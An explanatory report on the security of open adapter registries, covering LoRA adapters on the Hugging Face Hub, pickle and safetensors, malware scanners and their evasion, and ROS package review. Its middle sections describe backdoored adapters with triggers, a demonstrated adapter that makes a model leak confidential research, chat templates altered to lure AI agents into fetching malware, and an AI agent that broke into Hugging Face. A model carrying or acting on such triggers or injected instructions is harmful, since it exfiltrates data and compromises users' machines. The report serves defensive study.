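# Open Registries for Language Model and Robot Adapters: Publishing, Vetting and Security

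## What are adapters and adapter registries?

An adapter is an add-on that changes how an existing artificial intelligence model behaves, or that connects a robot to common software. People publish adapters in registries, which are online services where others can find them by name and install them. Two well-known registries are the Hugging Face Hub ("the Hub") and the package repositories of the Robot Operating System (ROS). The company Hugging Face hosts models, adapters, datasets and applications on the Hub. ROS is open-source software that the parts of a robot use to exchange messages. Registries let hobbyists and small laboratories build on work that would be far too expensive for them to repeat, but users are then running a stranger's file in their model or robot. The risk depends on the kind of file, who has checked it and what happens when a program loads it.

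### Learned numbers and written code

A *weight adapter* is a file of learned numbers, or weights, applied to a base model (a model already trained for general use). A *software adapter* is code that connects a robot, sensor or model to a common interface.

Language models have both weight adapters and software adapters. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical weight adapter, a coding assistant for Meta's model Llama-2-7B trained on about 20,000 programming examples. The package in ROS Index's *bob_llm repository* is a software adapter. It lets a robot's other programs exchange messages with any language model whose interface follows OpenAI's conventions, wherever that model runs, and contains no model itself.

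Robots also have both weight adapters and software adapters. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning with PEFT* explains how to train a weight adapter for SmolVLA, a policy (a model that turns a robot's observations into actions). On the software side, ROBOTIS publishes ROS packages that let other programs control its AI Worker robot and read the robot's sensors.

Nobody can work out what a weight adapter will do by reading it, as a patient programmer can with a software adapter. Liu and colleagues point out that users have no direct way to verify whether someone has tampered with an adapter's weights.

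### How LoRA works

Most talk of weight adapters concerns LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hugging Face calls "probably the most popular fine-tuning method to date". It comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft. (That paper reserves the word "adapter" for an older technique, which inserts extra layers into a model and slows it down. Common usage has since widened to include LoRA itself.)

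A language model does much of its work by multiplying its inputs by weight matrices, large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every grid, so each new task produces another model as large as the original. Hu and colleagues guessed that the *change* a new task requires is much simpler than the model, and that the product of two thin matrices could express it. They left the original matrix W frozen and trained only the thin ones, A and B:

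W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

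A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072 trained values, or 0.78% of the original. At two bytes per number, they take up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with about 34 megabytes for the full matrix. If α is 32, the factor α/r is 2, which doubles the correction.

The saving is in how many numbers someone has to train and store. The product BA is still a full 4096 by 4096 grid, and adding it can change every number in W, so a small file doesn't imply a small change in behaviour.

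Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two types of matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that a hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An adapter's size depends on its rank and on how many matrices it modifies. Liu and colleagues give about 10 megabytes for a Llama-2-7B adapter and 14 gigabytes for the model itself, while an example adapter in the documentation of the AI company Thinking Machines is 146 megabytes.

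The small size of adapter files encourages people to share them. They take seconds to upload, and a user who already has the base model can try a dozen in an afternoon, switching between them without reloading the base model. Liu and colleagues call this "share-and-play".

### Why an adapter needs its base model

A and B encode corrections to the base model's weights, so a LoRA file cannot produce text by itself. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes what its widely used adapter library saves: a file of adapter weights, a short configuration file, and a description for human readers that the library does not need. The configuration records details such as the type of adapter, the rank, the matrices to modify and the name of the base model.

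When a user asks for an adapter, Hugging Face's loading software finds that configuration file, reads the base model's name from it, loads that model and then applies the adapter. The adapter's publisher can therefore determine, with one line of text, which much larger model the user's computer downloads. The record is not always complete. Hugging Face recommends including the base model's name but does not list it among the minimum entries, and both of its sample configurations leave the base model's revision blank. An adapter's behaviour depends on the base model it is paired with, so test results for one pairing may not hold for another.

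Someone can also merge the adapter into the base model by computing W′ once and saving the result as an ordinary model. The merged model is as large as the original and runs as fast, but it has no separate adapter that a user could inspect or switch off. Subtracting BA restores the base model, as Hu and colleagues describe, but only someone who still has A and B can do this.

### Hosts of files and indexes of source code

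A registry gives each item a name, keeps track of its versions, stores it or records where it is, and lets people search for and download it. Registries differ in what they provide.

The Hub hosts adapters that publishers upload. A publisher can upload one with a single command, which, as Hugging Face explains, sends only the newly trained weights and leaves out the base model. Users then download the same file, which nobody rebuilds in between. Rebuilding a weight adapter would be difficult because it would mean repeating the training with the same data and settings.

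ROS lists its packages in a central index called rosdistro, a public collection of files on GitHub. The source code can be hosted elsewhere, according to *Index Your Packages* from ROS 2, the current generation of the software. Once a maintainer releases a package, a group of servers called the build farm compiles the source into installable binaries, which users on Ubuntu Linux can fetch with apt, the system's standard installer, as ROS 2's *Releasing a Package* describes. Package versions belong to a ROS distribution, a named edition of the whole system such as Jazzy or Lyrical.

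ROS Index is a search site built on the list. It covers unreleased code as well as released packages, and its *About* page encourages people to add theirs "no matter how volatile or buggy they are", so a listing there doesn't indicate quality.

The index arrangement has a security advantage because the binary on a user's robot comes from servers that the package's author does not run, and anyone can read the source. But a package can still include binaries that the build farm did not compile. ROS Index's *onnxruntime_vendor repository* describes a released package whose build downloads a ready-made binary of ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained models, from GitHub. The build farm compiles only the wrapper around it.

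### Nodes, topics and packages

A ROS system consists of nodes. ROS 2's *Nodes* defines a node as a participant in the system that should do one logical thing, such as reading a camera or driving the wheels. Nodes pass continuous data to each other over named channels called topics. When a node publishes data to a topic, every node that subscribes to the topic receives it. People install and remove this software in units called packages, according to *ROS Basics*, a set of university course notes.

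Subscribers generally use a message without checking which node sent it, though they can find out, according to ROS 2's *Topics*. This makes parts easy to swap. For example, a new camera driver can replace an old one, and the rest of the robot will still work. The same design implies that a node driving the motors will generally act on a command from any node.

*Announcing rosetta*, a post on the ROS community's forum, describes a package that connects ROS to policies made with LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library. The package runs a learned policy, subscribes to ROS topics for the policy's observations, and publishes the resulting actions, for example as velocity commands. A configuration file lists which topics are used for observations and which for actions. Individual developers still write much of this connecting code themselves. A working group described by OSRA, the Open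 Source Robotics Alliance, is only now creating standard interfaces for training and deploying learned policies.

### How learned weights reach a robot

The code and weights in such a set-up usually come separately. ROS repositories mainly distribute code, while hosts such as the Hub distribute most learned weights. *Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK*, for instance, describes how developers ran four recent policies from the Hugging Face ecosystem on a ROBOTIS arm through a ROS 2 interface.

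Some ROS packages connect the two channels by fetching weights for the user. The packages in llama_ros run language models inside a ROS system and download both the model and any LoRA adapters from Hugging Face when the user launches them. Each adapter has a scale, and setting it to zero turns the adapter off. The project's example applies two adapters at half strength to Phi-3.5-mini, although their names indicate that their publisher made them for Phi-3-mini. The matrices may well fit, and the result may even be useful, but the adapters were trained to correct a different set of weights.

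NVIDIA's *isaac_manipulator_asset_bringup* package can download learned models earlier, while the software builds, if the user turns that option on. The models come from NVIDIA's own catalogue, Google Drive and other sources, and include a detector for soup cans and a policy for inserting gears. These are whole models rather than adapters, but a package could download adapters the same way. A reviewer who reads only the source code of such a package has not examined the models it downloads.

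### Pickle and safetensors

Two of the models that NVIDIA's package fetches are PyTorch files. PyTorch is a leading library for building neural networks. Its traditional file format uses pickle, Python's general method for saving objects to disk, and pickle has a serious weakness.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out one after another. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, the instructions can import functions and call them. Python has a built-in function that runs any text as a program, so a pickle can in effect contain whatever code its author likes. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a harmless file that prints a taunt on loading and then returns exactly the data the user expected. A real attack could look just as normal from the outside. (The Hub scans uploads for suspicious imports, which helps but does not catch everything.)

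Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove the problem. Its *Crate safetensors* describes the file layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each matrix by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers. The format contains no instructions to execute, and it forbids unlisted gaps where someone could hide other material. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution, only lesser faults such as imprecise wording in the specification. Hugging Face's adapter library now saves in safetensors by default, but it still accepts the older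 format.

The guarantee covers only the weights file, and only one danger. A repository may also hold Python files, which some loading software will run. The safetensors library does not check the values it loads or how they will affect a model's behavior.

### Backdoors and triggers

An adapter can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Liu and colleagues imagine an adapter that answers medical questions well but recommends one company's brand whenever the input mentions a certain symptom, which is the trigger. The adapter answers every other question well, which helps it spread.

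In September 2026 Red Hat reproduced a laboratory attack in which a 35-megabyte safetensors adapter made a small language model forward confidential drug research to an outside address while answering the user normally. The subject matter alone triggered the attack, without a code word. Training the adapter took about six minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The data were invented and the email tool only wrote to a local file, so the demonstration shows that such an adapter is possible, not that anyone has used one.

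### Three questions about any download

A cryptographic signature can help users check whether an adapter comes from the person or organisation named on it. Hugging Face notes that a signed upload guarantees the file's origin, not its safety.

Whether a weight adapter runs code depends on its file format and on what else is in the repository. A software adapter always runs code, so the important questions are whose code it is and what it can access.

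An adapter may not behave as described even when a user is satisfied about its origin and code. A signed safetensors file from a publisher with a real name can still contain a backdoor in its weights or perform its task badly.

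## Who can publish on the Hugging Face Hub, and what does it check?

Anyone with an account can publish an adapter on the Hub without prior approval. Hugging Face runs automatic checks after the files are uploaded, and these lead to warnings rather than refusals. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) attributes both the Hub's value and its vulnerability to this openness.

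### From upload to use

Suppose a lawyer has trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise contracts. To publish it, she needs an account and an access token with write permission. The token is a secret string that her software sends in place of a password. She uploads the adapter to a repository named, for example, example-user/contract-summaries. The part before the slash is her namespace, and other people cannot publish there unless she lets them or they get hold of her token.

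A username does not prove its owner's identity, and the owner can change it. In November 2026, a new account published two fake models five hours apart under different usernames, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

A thief with the lawyer's token could replace her adapter with another file, and users would see it under her name. In July 2026, Hugging Face urged all its users to replace their tokens as a precaution after an intruder broke into its internal systems. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing servers. Strangers' uploads can therefore endanger the host as well as the people who download them.

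The lawyer's upload is a commit, a recorded change to the repository. Hub repositories use the version-control system Git (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025), so every commit has an identifier and earlier versions remain available. Her commit contains the weights file, the configuration file (adapter_config.json) and the model card, a description for human readers.

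The settings in adapter_config.json vary considerably between adapters. *GRAFT* (2026) collected 28 adapters for the lawyer's base model. Their ranks and scaling constants (α) both ranged from 8 to 128. Some modified two types of weight matrix, while others modified four or all seven.

The loading software reads α from the configuration file. Changing α from 16 to 32 would therefore double the adapter's correction, even if the weights file stayed identical. To be sure of getting the same adapter twice, a user has to fix the version of both files.

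The configuration also names the base model, and ordinary mistakes are common here. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 40 adapters from the Hub's search results for each of several base model families. Of the adapters that would load, 66% targeted a different base model from the one searched for. Another 18% had weights too close to zero to have much effect. Many of the mismatched adapters would work well on their own base model, so the 66% measures how often search results mislead, not how many adapters are broken.

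*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) found occasional adapters whose matrices had the wrong shape for the base model they named, or whose weights included abnormally large values or entries that were not numbers. Comparing an adapter's matrix shapes with those of its named base model at upload would catch the shape errors without running anything.

Like the configuration, the model card is the publisher's own description of the upload. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a malicious upload from March 2026 that was presented as a version of Qwen2 (a whole model, not an adapter). Such a model would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes.

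When another user wants the contract adapter, their software downloads the files and caches them on disk. Unless the user specifies a commit, the software fetches the newest version, which may differ from the one that earned the adapter its reputation. *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, by 黃 for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, reports that two publishers exploited this in November 2026 with five whole models. The models worked normally at first and attracted downloads, and then the publishers changed the chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation before a model processes it. Two of the models began opening their replies with a command that would install malware if the user ran it. The changes to the other three were meant to get AI agents to fetch the malware themselves.

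The last step is to merge the adapter into the base model or attach it at run time. Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT, has made this easy. In an example in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), enabling LoRA takes two additional commands. Programs that serve models to many users, such as vLLM and SGLang, can attach many adapters to one copy of the base model and process requests for different adapters together. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) considers a system with five hundred adapters of 2 gigabytes each. People using such a service may not know which adapter produced an answer or who published it.

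### How many models and adapters there are

Digregorio and colleagues counted over 2.1 million models on the Hub in 2025. 黃 reports that the security group Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026. The only figure for adapters is a rough one from *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, which put the number of LoRAs at "hundreds of thousands" in February 2026.

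Nobody reviews uploads by hand because there are too many. When the Hub held nearly 1.9 million models, Cisco reported that a new one arrived every seven seconds on average, which is about 12,300 a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, a single day's uploads would take more than 2,000 hours, a full working day for over 250 people, without counting new versions of existing models.

### The scans

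Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone commits a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The scan can take a few minutes. A badge then marks the file as ok or infected, and if any file in the repository is unsafe, a message warns visitors. A missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting to start, is still running or has failed. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove a suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again.

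The malware scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program from Cisco. It originally scanned for conventional malware but not for attacks through pickle files. Cisco has since updated it to detect such attacks in common model formats.

Hugging Face also built Picklescan, a scanner for pickle files. It runs whenever someone uploads a pickle file, and it reads the file's instructions without executing them. The file's page then lists every function or module the file imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face leaves users to decide whether a file is safe.

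Another scan looks for secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, that publishers have included by accident. It mainly protects the publisher, but it also helps users indirectly, because someone else could use a leaked token to alter the adapter.

Outside companies supply further scanners, and Hugging Face displays their findings beside its own:

- Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, has scanned files in public repositories since October 2024. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on it explains that it looks for dangerous pickle files and for similar problems in other formats, such as Keras. Visitors can open a report on each file.
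- The software company JFrog added its scanner in March 2025. When it finds code inside a model file, it analyses what the code would do, in order to reduce false alarms, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes.
- VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many malware detectors, announced in October 2025 that its findings would appear on the Hub's file pages, with links to its public reports.

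Users can still download a file that has a warning. JFrog (2025) found a legitimate model that was labelled "suspicious" but still had three million downloads a month. Protect AI and JFrog can block files automatically, but only for organisations that use their separate products.

### How the Hub combines the results

The Hub gives each file an overall label, the most severe result from any of its scanners. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested this in 2025 by uploading working attacks and, for comparison, harmless files. All the files were whole models, saved with the machine-learning library Keras or with Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a secure alternative to pickle.

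| Uploaded file | Harmful? | Overall label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, exploiting weak checks on imported functions | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras, switching off the library's safe mode | Yes | None (one scan never finished) |
| Keras, with embedded code that opens a command shell (two formats) | Yes | Unsafe |
| Skops, two different attacks | Yes | Safe |
| Pickle file with a Skops file name | Yes | Unsafe |
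| Keras, with embedded code that does nothing (two formats) | No | Unsafe |
| Keras, with no embedded code (two formats) | No | Safe |

Taking the most severe result helped with the first attack, because only Protect AI's scanner caught it and that warning set the overall label. But a false alarm from a single scanner can also set the overall label, which is why the harmless Keras files with embedded code were labeled unsafe.

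The results for Skops are more troubling because the Hub labelled files "Safe" even though none of the scanners could analyse the format. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model", and the Hub turned those results into "Safe". Picklescan relied on file names, so it classed a malicious pickle file as "not a pickle" when the name ended in .skops but flagged the same file when the name ended in .pkl.

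These labels matter because people rely on them. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said that a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through social media, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

### What 352,000 issues means

The best-known statistic about the Hub's safety comes from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*: by 1 April 2025, the company had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. It had scanned 4.47 million model *versions* from 1.41 million repositories, though The Next Web and others describe the total as more than four million models. The 51,700 flagged models are 3.7% of the scanned repositories if Protect AI counted repositories, or 1.2% of the scanned versions if it counted versions. Flagged models had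 about seven issues each on average.

Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocent. The 352,000 issues therefore include a lot of harmless code.

JFrog examined all the models that the Hub marked as unsafe because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. About 28,000 more models carried the milder "suspicious" label, many of them Keras models with embedded code. JFrog argues that users respond by ignoring the label.

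JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look bad. But Ali and Case later got a similar result. They ran four scanners, including Picklescan but not JFrog's, on 10,000 recent uploads. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, and manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious. That makes 98.6% of the flags false. (Ali and Case were presenting a new tool too, though their numbers do not flatter it: it found only 5 of the 8.)

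The disagreement is partly about what a warning should mean. Protect AI's rule may suit a bank that can reject every file capable of running code. I doubt it would work as well on a public page, where each user decides alone and people learn to click past a warning that is nearly always wrong.

Confirmed malicious models are much rarer than flagged ones. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to the Hub between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious models, about one in 2,560. They identify two of these as real-world malware. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more that were malicious, again including two real-world samples.

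One of the first two was disguised as a LoRA adapter, with a repository called test-lora-weights and file names typical of adapter weights. The files were not in the safetensors format, which none of the 41 malicious models used. When a program loaded the files, they collected information about the computer, including its user accounts and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), and sent it to outside servers.

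### Why lists of forbidden functions miss things

Picklescan marks a pickle file as unsafe if the file imports any function on a list of dangerous ones. But Python and its machine-learning libraries contain a vast number of functions, and many are harmless or dangerous depending on how a program uses them.

The Python function getattr fetches a part of an object by name. An image-recognition model may use it to fetch its own prediction function, while an attacker may use it to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands. Forbidding getattr causes false alarms. On a standard test set, Picklescan and another scanner, ModelScan, each wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless models, and Ali and Case trace the errors to getattr.

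Picklescan can miss attacks that use functions not on its list. It detected only 23 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on the Hub. The list lacked several functions that make network connections, such as those for sending email, and one that runs code to time it. The comparison favours Ali and Case's own tool, because the 41 include only models that it caught.

An attacker can also store the malicious code outside the published model. JFrog describes a model that the Hub marked as safe although it used an ordinary library function to download and load a second model, which contained the malicious code.

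Even a complete list does not help if the scanner cannot read the file. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on the Hub that Picklescan had not flagged, and named the technique "nullifAI". Both were whole models containing a reverse shell, code that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's.

PyTorch normally packs its pickle files in the ZIP format, but these were compressed with 7z. ReversingLabs thought this was probably why Picklescan missed them. The 7z format also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active attack.

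The pickle data in the files also broke off with an error shortly after the malicious instructions. To investigate this, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote a short text to disk, then damaged it by inserting a single byte near the end. Picklescan checked whether the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error and gave no warning about them. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it wrote the text before it reached the damaged byte.

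Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken pickle files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports the same response. The change dealt with that gap, but Picklescan still depended on a list and on being able to unpack whatever PyTorch could load.

The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 exploited that dependence. It also contained a reverse shell, this time packed in an old PyTorch format based on TAR, another way of bundling files. PyTorch could open it without special steps. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, every scanner result on the Hub was either "No issue" or "Queued", and users could download the model without a warning. It was downloaded 108 times in three days.

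One alternative is to list the functions a model is allowed to use and reject everything else. A research system called PickleBall does this. In Ali and Case's comparison, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones. A public registry that rejected about a fifth of its legitimate pickle files would anger many users.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in an isolated environment and monitors what it does to the computer. It flagged none of the 252 harmless models, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, for instance by just printing a message, and most of the rest failed to run properly in the test environment. An attacker could evade the tool by writing code that does nothing harmful until a certain date or input. Ali and Case therefore recommend using both kinds of scanner.

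Computing power does not seem to be an obstacle to scanning every new model. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, so three copies could keep up with the rate of new models that Cisco reported. That estimate leaves out download time. ModelShield also skips files larger than 5 gigabytes, but few adapters would be that large.

### Removal after a report

Hugging Face often acts quickly once somebody reports a malicious repository. It removed the fake Qwen2 model within two days. The account that changed its username in November 2026 had created 13 repositories, and ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face disabled them all on the day the first fake model appeared. The scanners had given no warning about one of the fake models, which contained no weights, only Python files that a loading program would run if the user allowed it.

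Malicious models can be downloaded many times before Hugging Face removes them. It took down the five models with altered chat templates three days after the alteration. By then they had 2,807 downloads in total, though many of those came before the templates were changed. Ali and Case found another malicious model within an hour of its upload, and it already had 126 downloads. Removing a model from the Hub also leaves copies in users' caches, so JFrog published detection rules that organisations can run on their own stored files.

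Outside researchers found every one of these cases. Hugging Face may delete other malicious uploads without publicity, so these cases don't show how much its own checks catch. They do mean that a malicious adapter with few users could stay up for a while if no researcher examines it.

Attackers can also return under a new name. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign that involved no models but used a Hub repository to distribute a malicious Android app. The repository accumulated more than 6,000 commits in under a month. Soon after it disappeared, another appeared with new icons and the same code.

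Some attackers seem to plan for takedowns. In late November 2026, 175 accounts put up 3,501 pages on Spaces, the part of the Hub for running applications, to lure Roblox players to password-stealing software. The attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Hugging Face disabled the affected Spaces after a report from JFrog. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the researchers believe the attackers expected each batch to last only a day or two and prepared the next one in advance.

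Models that help people make malware are harder to moderate than malware itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. In July 2026 the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety restrictions removed. Such a model may do exactly what its card promises, which leaves a malware scanner nothing to detect, so someone has to interpret the company's content policy. Stokel-Walker considers the issue more pressing since Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

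### Origin, code and behaviour

Of the three things a user needs to know about an adapter, the Hub's scans check only whether its files contain harmful code. The scans are useful but unreliable for pickle files and other formats that can run code. A "Safe" label adds little for a safetensors adapter, because its weights file cannot run code.

The scans do not establish who made an adapter. A successful upload shows only that the uploader had a working token for the account.

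The scanners also do not test how an adapter behaves. Protect AI and JFrog both advertise the detection of "architectural backdoors", which are extra operations built into a model's structure, but a LoRA weights file contains only matrices. Red Hat demonstrated an adapter that made a model leak confidential research. The adapter was a safetensors file, so it had no imports for Picklescan to list and no embedded code for JFrog's scanner to analyse.

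## Who can publish a ROS package, and what is reviewed?

Anyone can propose a ROS package, but others must approve it before users can install it with apt. Publishing is therefore much slower than on the Hub, where an upload is available at once. The reviewers look mainly at a package's licence, name and structure, and nobody is responsible for checking whether its code is safe.

### From source code to apt

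Suppose an engineer has written acme_gripper_driver, a driver for her company's new gripper. The source code is in a public Git repository, and she wants customers to be able to install the driver with apt.

She starts by adding an entry to rosdistro, the index on GitHub. Each ROS distribution has its own folder there, and the entry gives her repository's address, the branch to use and the project's status, such as "maintained". She submits the entry as a pull request, a proposed change that the index's maintainers can accept or reject. ROS 2 contributors are told to wait a few days for a review. Two maintainers share review duty each week, according to the project management committee that runs ROS (ROS PMC, 2026). Once a maintainer accepts the entry, the driver appears on ROS Index, but apt cannot install it yet.

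The engineer also needs a release team and a release repository. Both belong to ros2-gbp, a separate GitHub organisation whose maintainers create them on request. According to ROS's *Release Team / Repository*, a release team is a list of people who may release a package, and it can have just one member. The release repository stores the files that the build farm will use. Waiting for the maintainers can be one of the slowest steps. In the forum thread *Is ros2-gbp still accepts new repo?*, a contributor had waited almost a month, and another member replied that the maintainers process requests roughly every three or four weeks.

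To make the release, she raises the version number and runs a program called bloom, which prepares the release repository and opens another pull request against rosdistro. A maintainer usually takes one or two days to review and accept the request, according to ROS's *First Time Release*. The build farm then compiles the driver. If that works, the binaries appear in a testing repository within 24 to 48 hours.

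Ordinary users install from the main repository instead. Each distribution has a release manager, the "ROS Boss", who copies the testing repository into the main one every two to four weeks. After this sync, a customer can install the driver with one apt command.

A new package takes about nine weeks if every step takes its usual maximum. An update needs no new index entry or release repository, so it takes between two days and about a month. But release managers postpone syncs while they deal with updates that break other packages. According to ROS PMC's minutes for 1 September 2026, the Jazzy distribution had not had a sync since 18 June, nearly eleven weeks earlier. The manager of the newer Lyrical distribution was aiming for a sync every two weeks, according to ROS PMC's minutes for 18 August 2026.

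### What reviewers check

The guidelines that ROS publishes with the index tell reviewers to check five things about a new package:

- The source repository is public.
- The licence is an approved open-source one, preferably a popular one.
- Every package in the repository names its licence in package.xml, the file that describes the package.
- The repository also contains a LICENSE file, because the short name in package.xml can be ambiguous.
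- The repository contains at least one ROS package, which means at least one package.xml. Reviewers can make exceptions, but they rarely do.

The package's name must also follow the project's naming rules. None of these criteria concerns security or requires a reviewer to read the driver's code, run it or try it on a gripper.

Reviewers spend much of their time on names. According to ROS meeting notes, when someone submitted a package named apriltag_hitch_estimation, the reviewers decided on hitch_estimation_apriltag instead, so that nobody would think it was part of the apriltag project. AprilTags are printed markers that robots recognise with a camera. Checking names has some security value, because it makes it harder for an impostor to get a package into the index under a name that suggests someone else made it.

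The maintainers can block a package over its licence. In August 2026 they blocked Swift DDS, a product for passing messages between nodes, because it did not have an open-source licence.

Reviewers have little guidance beyond the rules on names and licences. On 1 September 2026 they discussed a package that collected copies of other projects' robot descriptions, the files that give a robot's shape and joints. One maintainer asked whether the index should accept it, since the copies would gradually diverge from the originals. Another pointed out that the project had no stated content guideline or quality standard, so reviewers were debating each case from the beginning. A week later, the reviewers agreed to accept the package after its author agreed to rename it and explained that it was meant as realistic test data, according to the ROS PMC's minutes for 8 September 2026. A maintainer has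 agreed to draft guidelines.

The maintainers describe the index in different ways. ROS PMC's minutes for 25 August 2026 record that the project accepts packages "from the whole world rather than curating a fixed set", while the minutes for 1 September describe rosdistro as a curated set, more like a Linux distribution than an open-upload index. Both descriptions are fair, because a person approves each package but almost anyone who fills in the forms correctly can expect approval.

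ROS reviews code in its own core repositories much more closely. According to ROS's *Core maintainer guide*, at least one maintainer other than the author must approve each change, and reviewers look for correct code and tests. This rule does not cover third-party packages such as the gripper driver, so if the engineer works alone, she may be the only person who has ever read its code.

### What automation adds

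A program called rosdistro-reviewer now does some of the clerical work, posting comments soon after the engineer opens her pull request. It checks that new dependency names follow the conventions, that the operating systems listed are still supported, and that the files are spaced and indented correctly. The forum post *New automation for validating rosdistro changes*, which followed a talk at the community's 2024 conference, says the aim was to give contributors faster feedback and help reviewers decide more quickly.

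ROS Infrastructure's *rosdistro-reviewer* describes a program that examines proposed changes to the index and the dependency database. The program does not analyse the source code that an index entry points to. In August 2026 the committee planned to add an automatic check of a package's declared licence, because it would be kinder for software to refuse a package at the start than for people to reopen the question later.

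The build farm is another check because a package that does not compile cannot reach users. If it keeps failing, the release manager may remove it from the index. But harmful code can still compile, and the automated checks also miss many accidental problems. For instance, a package that includes its own version of a system library can conflict with the existing one during installation, stop other packages from compiling, or make them crash. According to ROS's guidelines, the release process automatically detects only the installation conflict.

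### Updates after approval

Packages are mostly checked only once, when they are accepted into the index. The committee acknowledged in August that nothing re-checks them afterwards. It was discussing licences because several existing packages, including the driver for Universal Robots' widely used arms, contained material without an approved open-source licence. The short-term plan was to remove those packages.

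The committee also noted that inspection fails entirely when a package fetches other software during the build, as onnxruntime_vendor does.

When the engineer releases version 1.1 of her driver, bloom opens a new pull request and a person still has to accept it. But the pull request changes an entry in the index, typically a version number. A reviewer who wants to see what has changed in the driver has to look elsewhere, and the guidelines do not ask for that. (If she releases the driver into another ROS distribution, the criteria for new packages apply again, even though it is already in the index.)

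According to ROS, the build farm compiles the copy of the code stored in the release repository, not the newest code in the company's repository. An attacker who altered only the company's code would therefore have to wait until someone made a release. The copy can also differ from the original, because bloom has a setting for applying patches, so a cautious customer should read the release repository rather than the company's.

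Control of the release repository therefore matters. *Ros2-gbp release repository permissions are now managed via GitHub repository* explains that several teams can share one repository and that most of the original teams were made up of past contributors. The team lists are public, so anyone can see who has access.

Access can last longer than it should. ROS's release guide tells maintainers to create a GitHub token that never expires and save it in a text file on their computer. A thief who copied that file could prepare a release in the maintainer's name. Someone would still have to accept the pull request, but it would look like any other update. In July 2026 the committee was reviewing access to the project's core repositories and expected about 60 people to lose it. Some of the accounts were left over from organisations no longer involved with ROS.

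Reviewers can give changes of ownership extra attention. According to ROS, when somebody proposed a new owner for the repository of rplidar_ros, a driver for laser scanners, the reviewers held the request until another maintainer approved it. This caution is sensible because a new owner can change everything in later updates.

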